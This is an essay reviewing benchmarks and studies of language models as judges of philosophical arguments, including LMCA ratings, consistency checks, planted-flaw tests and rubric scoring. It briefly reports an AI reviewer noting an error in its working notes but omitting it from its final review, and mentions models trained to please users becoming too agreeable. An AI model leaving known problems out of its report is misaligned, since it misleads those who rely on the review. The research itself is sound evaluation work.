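Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Alice defends the theory. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, where it seems to matter how a person causes a death and not only how many people die. Or he could object that the theory breaks down if the amount of welfare is infinite.

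We can say quite a lot about Bob's objections to utilitarianism without settling whether it is true, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't already addressed them. If she has said she is only concerned with finite cases, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant. The objection from intuition attacks something more central to her view, but the one about infinity is harder to dispute.

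Part (a) might be true because a person can judge one of Bob's objections by following one piece of reasoning, whereas to judge utilitarianism she has to weigh every argument for and against it, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

### A bad criticism that a model rated 0.9

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset to test models on this kind of judgement, which they later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a position, which can be anything from a single claim to a long essay, with a criticism of it. Experts rate the criticism from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety and politics.

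One of the positions concerns the view that nobody can derive a conclusion about what someone ought to do from purely descriptive premises. It offers this as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor criticism, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. Another criticism is that the "ought" comes in with the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

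Three people rated both criticisms, and Claude Opus 4 rated the one about the first premise.

| Dimension | What it measures | First premise: three people | First premise: Claude Opus 4 | Second premise: three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on what the criticism attacks | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the criticism refutes what it attacks | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
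| Correctness | How much of the criticism is true | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

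The model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", which is why the criticism fails. It then wrote that the premise implicitly makes a moral claim anyway, and called the criticism excellent. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much reasoning. Showing the model rated examples prevents some but not all of these mistakes.

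The human ratings aren't perfect either. The criticism of the first premise also says, correctly, that the argument is valid, so a correctness score of zero is too harsh. One person gave it zero for correctness and 0.10 for strength, a combination that the rubric rules out. A defender of the position could also reply that the second premise is about how reliable one woman is, and is no more a moral claim than "everything in this atlas is true" is a claim about rivers, so full marks for the criticism of that premise may be generous. But that criticism identifies the premise that the dispute depends on, and the criticism of the first premise doesn't.

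### What the ratings mean

The rubric gives centrality and strength fairly exact meanings. Suppose a position says that a project will succeed if either of two methods works, and that each has an independent 50% chance of working. The project then has a 75% chance of success. If the first method were certain to fail, that chance would drop by a third, to 50%, so a criticism of that method has a centrality of about 0.33. If the criticism only halves our confidence in the method, its strength is 0.5. Centrality times strength is about 0.17, which matches the relative fall in the project's chance of success, from 75% to 62.5%.

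Some of the other rules are conventions that a sensible person might not share. Raters give no weight to appeals to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject a view. When a position is ambiguous, they mainly judge the criticism against the plausible reading on which it is weakest. They also give little credit to a criticism whose point is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know it.

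Cooper and colleagues score a machine judge in two ways. One is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares criticisms of the same position using only their overall ratings. The error for each pair is zero if the judge puts the two criticisms in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the two human ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them equally.

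For example, suppose a person gives three criticisms 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The judge has reversed the first two, which costs 0.4, and has the other two pairs in the right order. Its error for this position is

(0.4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13.

A judge that guessed would lose half of each difference on average, or about 0.27. The error for the whole dataset is the average over positions. Weighting by the difference makes sense because ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45 may not be a mistake.

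This measure can miss the kind of error that Claude Opus 4 made. If a judge gives the bad criticism 0.9 and the good one 0.95, the order is right and the ranking error is zero. The second measure avoids this by averaging the distances between the machine's and the person's ratings. Half of the weight goes to the overall rating, a fifth to the product of strength and centrality, a tenth each to correctness and clarity, and a twentieth each to the other two dimensions. (For criticisms that the person found very unclear, only clarity and the overall rating count.) Against Emery Cooper's ratings, which are the middle ones of each three in the table, Claude Opus 4's error on the bad criticism was

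0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73.

Its average over the dataset was 0.242.

### How well the raters agreed

The 2025 version had 951 rated criticisms of 442 positions. Cooper rated 946 of them and five other people rated some, so the quality of the ratings depends heavily on whether others would agree with her. To find out, the team took a random set of 52 criticisms of 19 positions. Four people, including Cooper, rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

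The figures below are average distances from the group's final average rating, using the second measure.

| Rater | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| The four people who rated everything, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| The same four, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after checking her own work but before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

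Checking her own work reduced Cooper's distance from the final average by more than a third before she had heard anyone else's reasons. Some of the early disagreement was therefore probably carelessness and not a difference in standards. (She could consult the ratings of the best machine judges while checking, but felt that this helped much less than rereading.)

The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. Leaving those ratings out would add at most about 0.02 to the human figures, so GPT-5 would still be furthest from the average. The gap between GPT-5 and the least accurate person could, however, be due to chance.

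A larger comparison doesn't have this problem, because it compares all the other ratings with Cooper's first ratings. On the 209 criticisms that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other colleagues each rated more than 100 criticisms. Their average differences from Cooper were 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same criticisms.

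After the discussion, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two people. Three remained large.

One was about interpretation, and the raters continued to find one another's readings implausible.

Another criticism was of an argument that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The criticism is that, on this view, someone whose government removes his legs at birth is unfree to walk but someone born without legs is not, which is unintuitive. The four overall ratings in the paper are 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and the dispute was over how compelling the example is. Someone who already thinks that freedom is about interference will probably find it less compelling.

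The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The criticism is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners shouldn't override even for equality. The overall ratings are 0.45, 0.13, 0.70 and 0.40. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that people would rather choose, so they may have already taken the objection into account, but it could be decisive even if they have.

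Both of these are disputes in political philosophy. That may be a coincidence, but political arguments could plausibly be harder to rate than arguments about logic, because more of them end in a conflict between values that each side already knows about.

### How much of the thesis this supports

The most direct evidence for part (a) comes from the rating test, where raters disagreed about whether one criticism's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the criticism was. Cooper and colleagues also point out that few big debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides often accept that particular arguments are important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments.

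But the raters never scored the conclusions, so we can't compare their agreement about arguments with their agreement about conclusions. People can also accept that an argument is important and still disagree about how strong it is. Sometimes judging the argument requires judging the conclusion. If a position rests on the existence of God and a criticism denies it, a rater can't score the criticism's correctness without taking a view on whether God exists. The thesis seems most plausible for criticisms that find a gap in the reasoning, as in Aunt Dahlia's case, and least plausible for those that reject a premise people already dispute.

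The evidence for part (b) is indirect. Many of the raters' disagreements arose because context was missing. For example, one position holds that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The criticism appeals to the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find that view attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it, and raters had to decide whether to take these into account. A longer position that discussed these arguments would have removed the doubt. But nobody has tested this by having people rate the same criticisms with and without the background. A longer text also gives readers more to interpret differently.

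Part (c) does worse, because Cooper and colleagues found that centrality, their own example of an aspect that may be easier to judge separately, is often impossible to separate from strength. One position is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets them vote honestly without strategy. A criticism is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally still has to decide strategically whether to approve both. Four people's ratings of the criticism's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. They agreed about how much the criticism damages the case for approval voting and disagreed only about how to divide that damage between centrality and strength, so the team never scores models on either dimension alone. Disagreements about correctness were easier to resolve, because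 they often came from misjudging what proportion of the claims were true.

The only support for the second part of the thesis, that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, is that people do reach conclusions this way. Even if Alice knew how central and how strong each of Bob's two objections was, she would still have to decide whether together they are enough to make her give up utilitarianism. If the objections overlap, she can't just add up their scores.

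### Six raters who know each other

The obvious objection is that the ratings come from a small group of colleagues. One of them, Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version, and the ranking errors for that version use only her ratings. The group also wrote the rubric and some of the criticisms it rated, and it reports that its own long criticisms are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a criticism, but they often recognised the style.

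The agreement between Cooper and the other raters shows that her ratings aren't merely personal, but it can't show that people outside the group would agree with them. The agreement after discussion is especially weak evidence of that, because by then the raters had spent hours learning one another's reasons. Like the critics in Hume's essay, they could be reliable judges or could share a prejudice. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

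Evidence from other groups is limited. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes an exercise in which language models repeatedly look for counterexamples to the analysis of a concept and then repair the analysis. For instance, the Pope is a counterexample to defining a bachelor as an unmarried man, since he is unmarried but hardly a bachelor. The paper notes that well-trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample, but reports significant convergence between humans and models. So philosophical judgement isn't purely personal, at least for this kind of criticism. Counterexamples are probably among the easier criticisms to assess, because a single case either fits the definition or doesn't.

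Philosophers' standards may also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026), published on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As they grew more familiar with AI and more impressed by its formal competence, they became stricter about what they regarded as real philosophical thinking. They may have learned to notice what was missing, or they may have changed their definition to exclude machines. The study is small, and it examined what counts as philosophy, not how strong a criticism is. But if judgements of strength change in the same way, ratings from 2025 won't match the ones philosophers would give a few years later.

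A good test of the objection would be to give the 52 criticisms and the rubric to philosophers who have never worked with the group. If their ratings were about as close to Cooper's as her colleagues' were, the objection would be much weaker. If not, it would be worth checking whether they disagreed about the arguments or about conventions, such as how to read an ambiguous position. A disagreement about conventions wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had judged badly.

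### How good the models are

In 2025, GPT-5 came first on both measures. Lower figures are better in each column.

| Judge | Ranking error | Average distance from Cooper's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | – |

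The top three models' ranking errors are too close to show which model is best. GPT-5's error is 46% of the error from guessing, which is equivalent to putting about 77% of the pairs in the right order, with more weight on pairs that Cooper rated further apart. This is a real but moderate skill. Predicting the absolute ratings was even harder. Measured by average squared error, only a few of the best models predicted the overall ratings better than giving every criticism the dataset's average, a little over 0.3.

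Several features of the test could have made the models look better or worse than they are. Criticisms written by models were disproportionately weak and those written by the researchers were mostly strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style. But the team also deliberately added criticisms on which the best machine judges disagreed, which made the test harder for those judges. The prompt for the ranking test included a short description of the overall rating but not the full rubric. A model could therefore lose points for breaking a rule it had never seen, for example by reading an ambiguous position charitably or giving some credit to an objection that the position already accounted for.

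Newer and larger models were generally better judges, although Cooper and colleagues had worried that newer models might be worse, for example because training a model to please users can make it too agreeable. This is some evidence that skill at judging arguments can improve along with general ability, even though nobody can check most of the verdicts mechanically.

Extended reasoning made little difference. Among ten pairs of models with and without it, the version with it did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were tiny. Cooper and colleagues suggest that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. But every model was prompted to think step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning first. The comparison therefore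 tests only whether training in longer reasoning adds anything to that.

### The 2026 version

By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded LMCA to 560 positions, 1,461 criticisms and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the criticisms. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the LMCA score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Higher scores are now better, and they can't be compared with the errors from 2025.

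The correlation doesn't measure uniform leniency, since adding 0.2 to every rating leaves it unchanged. It also covers all the criticisms at once, whereas the ranking error compares only criticisms of the same position. A judge can therefore raise its correlation by recognising that one position received better criticisms than another.

Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85.

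The LMCA score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two benchmarks of logical consistency and decision theory make up the other 40%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August, 73.6. The other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling in about a year.

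It is still unclear whether extended reasoning has become more useful, because all the models on the 2026 leaderboard ran at their highest effort settings. Examples seem to help. A model given the rubric and three rated criticisms of a position can rate a fourth fairly accurately, and the team uses this method to assess how well other models write criticisms.

### Debate speeches and short arguments

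Two other studies used many more raters but a less exact question. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches for debates on topics such as banning anonymous posts. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and fifteen people had rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its side. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and computer systems had produced the rest. Some of these systems assembled arguments written by people, and one used GPT-2.

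Some models agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, but they also gave lower scores, especially to machine-generated speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the models were more decisive and that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out extreme opinions. But averaging can't explain the low scores for the GPT-2 speeches, because it narrows the spread of the ratings without changing their mean. We can't tell from the ratings whether the people were too kind to GPT-2, whose writing is often incoherent, or the model was too harsh.

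This difference in level affects which judge looks best. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual raters more than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did, because the spread of its scores was closer to theirs, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. Most of the larger models ranked the speeches slightly better when they wrote out their reasoning, but o3, which was trained to reason at length, did relatively poorly.

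Ranking the speeches well on this test doesn't necessarily show skill at judging arguments. They came from sources of very different quality, so a judge could do well by telling a practised debater from GPT-2. The question also covered structure, style and persuasive force. LMCA's rubric excludes much of this and is mainly about whether a criticism damages the position.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, kept the logical, rhetorical and dialectical branches separate. They tested 12 openly available models on 1,271 short arguments about 20 topics. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs, choosing the better argument on each branch or declaring a tie. The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ such that

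probability that i beats j = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The strengths that best fit all the results give a ranking of the arguments, even though most pairs were never compared directly.

The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowd workers' choices with a kappa of 0.493. Its scores correlated with the workers' scores at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the type of correlation. The models gave different answers across three runs in fewer than 8% of cases.

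Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so agreement between workers is unknown and can't serve as an upper limit for these figures. Single judgements by crowd workers are probably very noisy, but each argument appeared in about 22 pairs, so random mistakes should partly cancel out in the scores. The modest correlations suggest that the models and the workers also applied somewhat different standards.

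This study provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps. Ocampo and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to consider each part of a quality in turn, but the models had to answer with only "A", "B" or "Tie", so they couldn't write out any steps, which is how language models normally reason through a problem.

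## Tests that do not need the correct overall verdict

A funder may have no trustworthy ratings to compare with a machine judge's, because qualified readers disagree or nobody has paid them to read. The funder can still test the judge by checking whether any of its answers contradict each other, or whether it scores a damaged draft above the original. Either is a fault, regardless of how good the original is.

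### Logical consistency

Suppose a judge gives a 30% probability that the app beats the workbook. In a separate conversation, it gives a 40% probability that the app beats the workbook and schools keep using the app. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more probable. We don't know which number is wrong, but whatever the right probabilities are, the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

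ACCoRD, one of the three benchmarks in Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this kind of check to questions in philosophy and similar fields. It contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by language models. One type requires a model's probability for A to be at least as high as its probability for A and B together. Others concern how a model ranks several options. An automated pipeline checked all the constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers then checked and approved by hand. The hand check matters because a badly worded constraint could penalise a model whose answers were fine.

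Leading models already score above 95% on older tests of logical consistency, according to *LogiConBench*, but the best scores on ACCoRD are well below its maximum. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers to a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on that set by default.

A judge can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Suppose every qualified referee would call the argument in the fractions proposal weak. A judge gives a 90% probability that the argument is strong, 10% that it isn't, and 60% that it is strong and will persuade the panel. These numbers obey the rules of probability, but the judge is badly mistaken. Rankings have the same problem, since a judge that always prefers the longer argument will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when the longer argument is worse.

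Forecasts let researchers measure how closely consistency and accuracy are related, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied consistency checks to forecasting models. To be consistent, for example, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest can't be lower for a later year. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared results on ten checks with forecasters' actual errors. They measured inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

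The results depended heavily on the check. One check requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of A and B. Across forecasters, inconsistency on this check correlated with error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Another check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Its correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate. The study tested only a few models, which are now old, and some of the positive correlations exist simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

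A forecaster that knows nothing can pass many of these checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies three of them, but by the conditions they list, it satisfies seven of the ten. It fails the check on conditional probabilities because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which may partly explain why that check is so informative.

They also tried to improve a small model, GPT-4o mini, by adjusting its forecasts to reduce contradictions between them. If it gave an event a 50% probability, and 60% when the question was reworded, the adjustment moved the first forecast to about 55%. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This is understandable, since averaging two guesses adds no information about the event.

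### Changes that should not matter

A funder can also change something irrelevant, such as the order of two proposals, and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge then prefers the other proposal, it has made a mistake. But a judge that always prefers the more confidently written proposal will pass this test.

It isn't always clear whether a change is irrelevant. The order of two proposals is irrelevant, but a shorter version of a proposal may leave out a detail that mattered. Replacing "weak" with "unconvincing" in the question can change its meaning, since an argument may fail to convince a particular panel without being weak. The author's name shouldn't affect a verdict on the argument, but it could reasonably affect a verdict on feasibility, because a team that has finished five trials will probably finish a sixth.

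*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates such tests. The researchers tried it on four judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges scored school pupils' argumentative essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on chatbot responses from two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

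| Change to the text | Essays | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Indented lines | 40.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 72.5% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format do more harm than changes of wording. The top row makes this doubtful. The judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so the 40% for indented essays doesn't mean that indentation altered the other 60% of the scores. Five of the six changes appeared to raise the match rate, but probably by chance, because each test used only about ten essays. A match also had to be exact, and on the unchanged essays the judges missed the expected score by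 only about 0.8 points on average.

Format changes look worse than paraphrasing on HarmBench, but better on FORTRESS. The fall from 83.3% to 57.5% on FORTRESS is the clearest sign in the table that an irrelevant change affected the verdicts. But GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly, although the researchers reviewed them.

A cleaner test would compare each verdict on an altered text with the same judge's verdict on the original. It would also measure how often the judge changes its verdict when the text stays the same, and subtract that rate from the result.

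### Planted flaws

A person who can't say how good a draft is can still make it worse on purpose. For example, deleting the sentences in the fractions proposal that explain who will use the result weakens its case that the work is important. If a judge's average score for the draft doesn't fall after the deletion, the judge has missed the difference.

Most researchers who use this method plant errors in scientific papers and check whether a machine review mentions them. The AAAI-26 system found 64% of the errors planted in its test. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 papers with planted errors that undermine a key claim, and GPT-5, the best model tested, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several review systems caught 27% of the errors in 115 papers. These figures don't show which system is best, because the errors, papers and scoring rules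 all differed.

Comparisons within one test are more useful. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, as they should if they are responding to the flaws. The strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two openly available models that specialise in reviewing missed nearly all the errors, including the blatant ones.

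A missed flaw shows that the review is incomplete only if the flaw was worth mentioning, and many of the AAAI-26 errors were not. Even then, the model may have noticed the flaw, since *ProReviewer* sometimes recorded an error in its working notes and then left it out of the final review.

Planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones, so finding them is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to put 100 errors, based on a list of 62 types, into ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that models found them too easily for the test to be useful. To make better errors, the researchers had to delete text from the papers as well as insert mistakes.

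Deletion helps because an inserted mistake usually contradicts the rest of the paper. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a paper reports a 2.25-fold speedup, and the planted error changes the figure to 2.5-fold in one place but not in the results. A reader can catch that by comparing two numbers, without understanding the research.

Natural mistakes often leave no such trace. When the fractions proposal's author forgets to double the sample size, she writes 49 pupils per group and then budgets for 98 pupils in total. The draft is consistent, so a reader has to redo the calculation to find the error. Someone who plants the same error in a correct draft may change 98 to 49 in one sentence but leave the budget at 196 pupils.

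*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems on real mistakes in papers and on contradictions inserted by a language model. Every system did worse on the real mistakes. The paper suggests that the inserted contradictions may also stand out because of unnatural wording. But the real mistakes may have been of different types, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because the contradictions were planted.

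Dev and colleagues tested judges on 32 records of AI agents at work. The agent broke a rule in 16 of them and complied in the other 16, so the test also counted false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and accepted 15 of the compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but accepted only 12 compliant records. Both models judged 26 of the 32 records correctly, but a test with only violations would have made Gemini look better.

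### Declining to take sides

A good judge asked to rank the fractions trial against the survey of coastal erosion should say that qualified people would disagree, or ask what the funder's purpose is. Questions on which people are known to disagree can test whether a judge does this.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. One was whether it is better to have a large social circle than a few close friends. They gave the questions to five models in several ways:

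- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable.
- As a judge of pairs, it saw a short answer for each side and could pick one or declare a tie. The same model had written both answers.
- As a judge of single answers, it scored each side separately from 0 to 10. Equal scores counted as neutral.

The models were fairly neutral when answering questions, especially controversial ones and those about matters of taste. All five became less neutral in every category when judging pairs, and their share of neutral verdicts on matters of taste fell by 72 to 96 percentage points. The results were more mixed when they gave single scores. Neutrality still fell on matters of taste, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose by 50 points on questions about what caused an event.

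These models are old, but the method shows that a model's caution in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave as a judge, so a developer who uses a model to choose between answers has to test it in that role.

It is less clear that the judges made mistakes. They were told to compare the answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one answer can be better argued than another even if the question has no agreed answer. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning, but also give examples of judges taking definite positions, such as recommending sport on television over live sport because it is more convenient. To test whether a judge is favouring the better argument or a particular side, one could have people match the answers for quality before the judge compares them, or check whether the judge still favours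 the same side when that side has the worse answer.

Some of the questions may also have better answers than the label "no consensus" suggests. One is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question belongs in the collection. Finally, a model that calls everything debatable would get a perfect score for neutrality, so the test is useful only alongside questions that deserve a definite answer.

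### Splitting a judgement into items

When nobody can settle whether an argument is weak, people may still be able to settle smaller questions about it. A rubric turns the answers into a score. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, use the weighted average

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Each a is 1 if the text satisfies that item and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the item's weight.

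Current models check single items well. RuVerBench, the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, contains 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a research report or a long record of an AI agent writing code satisfies one item. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, agreed on 90.4%, and resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so a judge that always says "yes" gets 50.

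| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models scored close to the human annotators, whose scores are slightly inflated because their labels helped determine the right answers. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did little better than guessing on research reports. The items were equally checkable for every judge, so checkability alone didn't make a judge accurate.

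The researchers had also removed items that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence. The high scores therefore don't show that models can decide whether an argument "makes a compelling case", a criterion that a funder might well include in a rubric.

The judges' main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as enough and adding requirements that the item didn't contain. The three leading models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, so a second model could catch many of the first one's errors. A second model would help less with broader judgements, where models tend to share mistakes.

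Small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge gets each item right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all the items on a ten-item rubric right only about 60% of the time. Checking several items at once to save money can make this worse. On the coding records, every model tested was less accurate when it checked four or five items together.

A larger problem is that a text can pass every item on a rubric and still be poor. Suppose a rubric for judging the importance of the fractions trial has three items: the draft names someone who would use the result (weight 2), gives a figure for how many pupils struggle (weight 1), and names a decision the result is relevant to (weight 1).

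The first draft names the county's head of schools, gives the share of pupils who struggle (40%), and mentions her choice between the app and the workbook, so it scores (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. But in this draft she has just signed a ten-year contract for the app, so the trial will come too late to affect her choice. In the second draft she will choose next year, after the results arrive, but there is no figure for struggling pupils. It scores (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, although its argument is much better.

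The funder could add a fourth item, that the decision is still open. With a weight of 1, both drafts score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. With a weight of 2, the second draft scores 5 ÷ 6 and the first scores 4 ÷ 6. To choose a weight that puts the drafts in the right order, the funder must first decide which argument is better. A failed item shows that the text lacks one particular thing, but how much that matters is part of the overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

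Yes-or-no items also produce many ties. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, a judge averaged 64.9 across ten sets of test questions when it judged answers directly, 42.1 when it scored each answer separately with a rubric, and 71.3 when it used a rubric with both answers side by side. Rubrics can therefore help a judge compare texts even when the separate scores are poor. To reduce ties, Jiang and colleagues replace each yes or no with the model's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no". This preserves differences in the model's confidence, but it can't add an item missing from the rubric.

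### Settled questions near open ones

The last approach is to test a judge on questions that have known answers but resemble questions without them. DTBench, another part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, does this for decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The questions in DTBench concern cases where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do.

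The best-known relative of these cases is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing £1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put £1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected result, given that you perform it. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × £1,000,000, or £990,000, and taking both has one of 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000, or £11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Whether you should follow it is an open question, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking both boxes always gets you £1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

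According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box. Only the 407 count towards the score. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

Failure on the 407 questions would be strong evidence against a judge's reliability, since a judge that can't work out what evidential decision theory recommends can't properly assess an objection to it. There is also some reason to expect a judge that does well on the questions to assess arguments well, because both tasks require keeping track of unusual assumptions and following an argument to its conclusion. More capable models have generally been better at judging philosophical arguments too.

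But people can agree on the answers to the 407 questions because there is an accepted method for working them out. The open questions remain open partly because no such method settles them, so a model could learn the method perfectly and still have poor judgement about which considerations matter. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, a weakness that a calculation about boxes wouldn't reveal.

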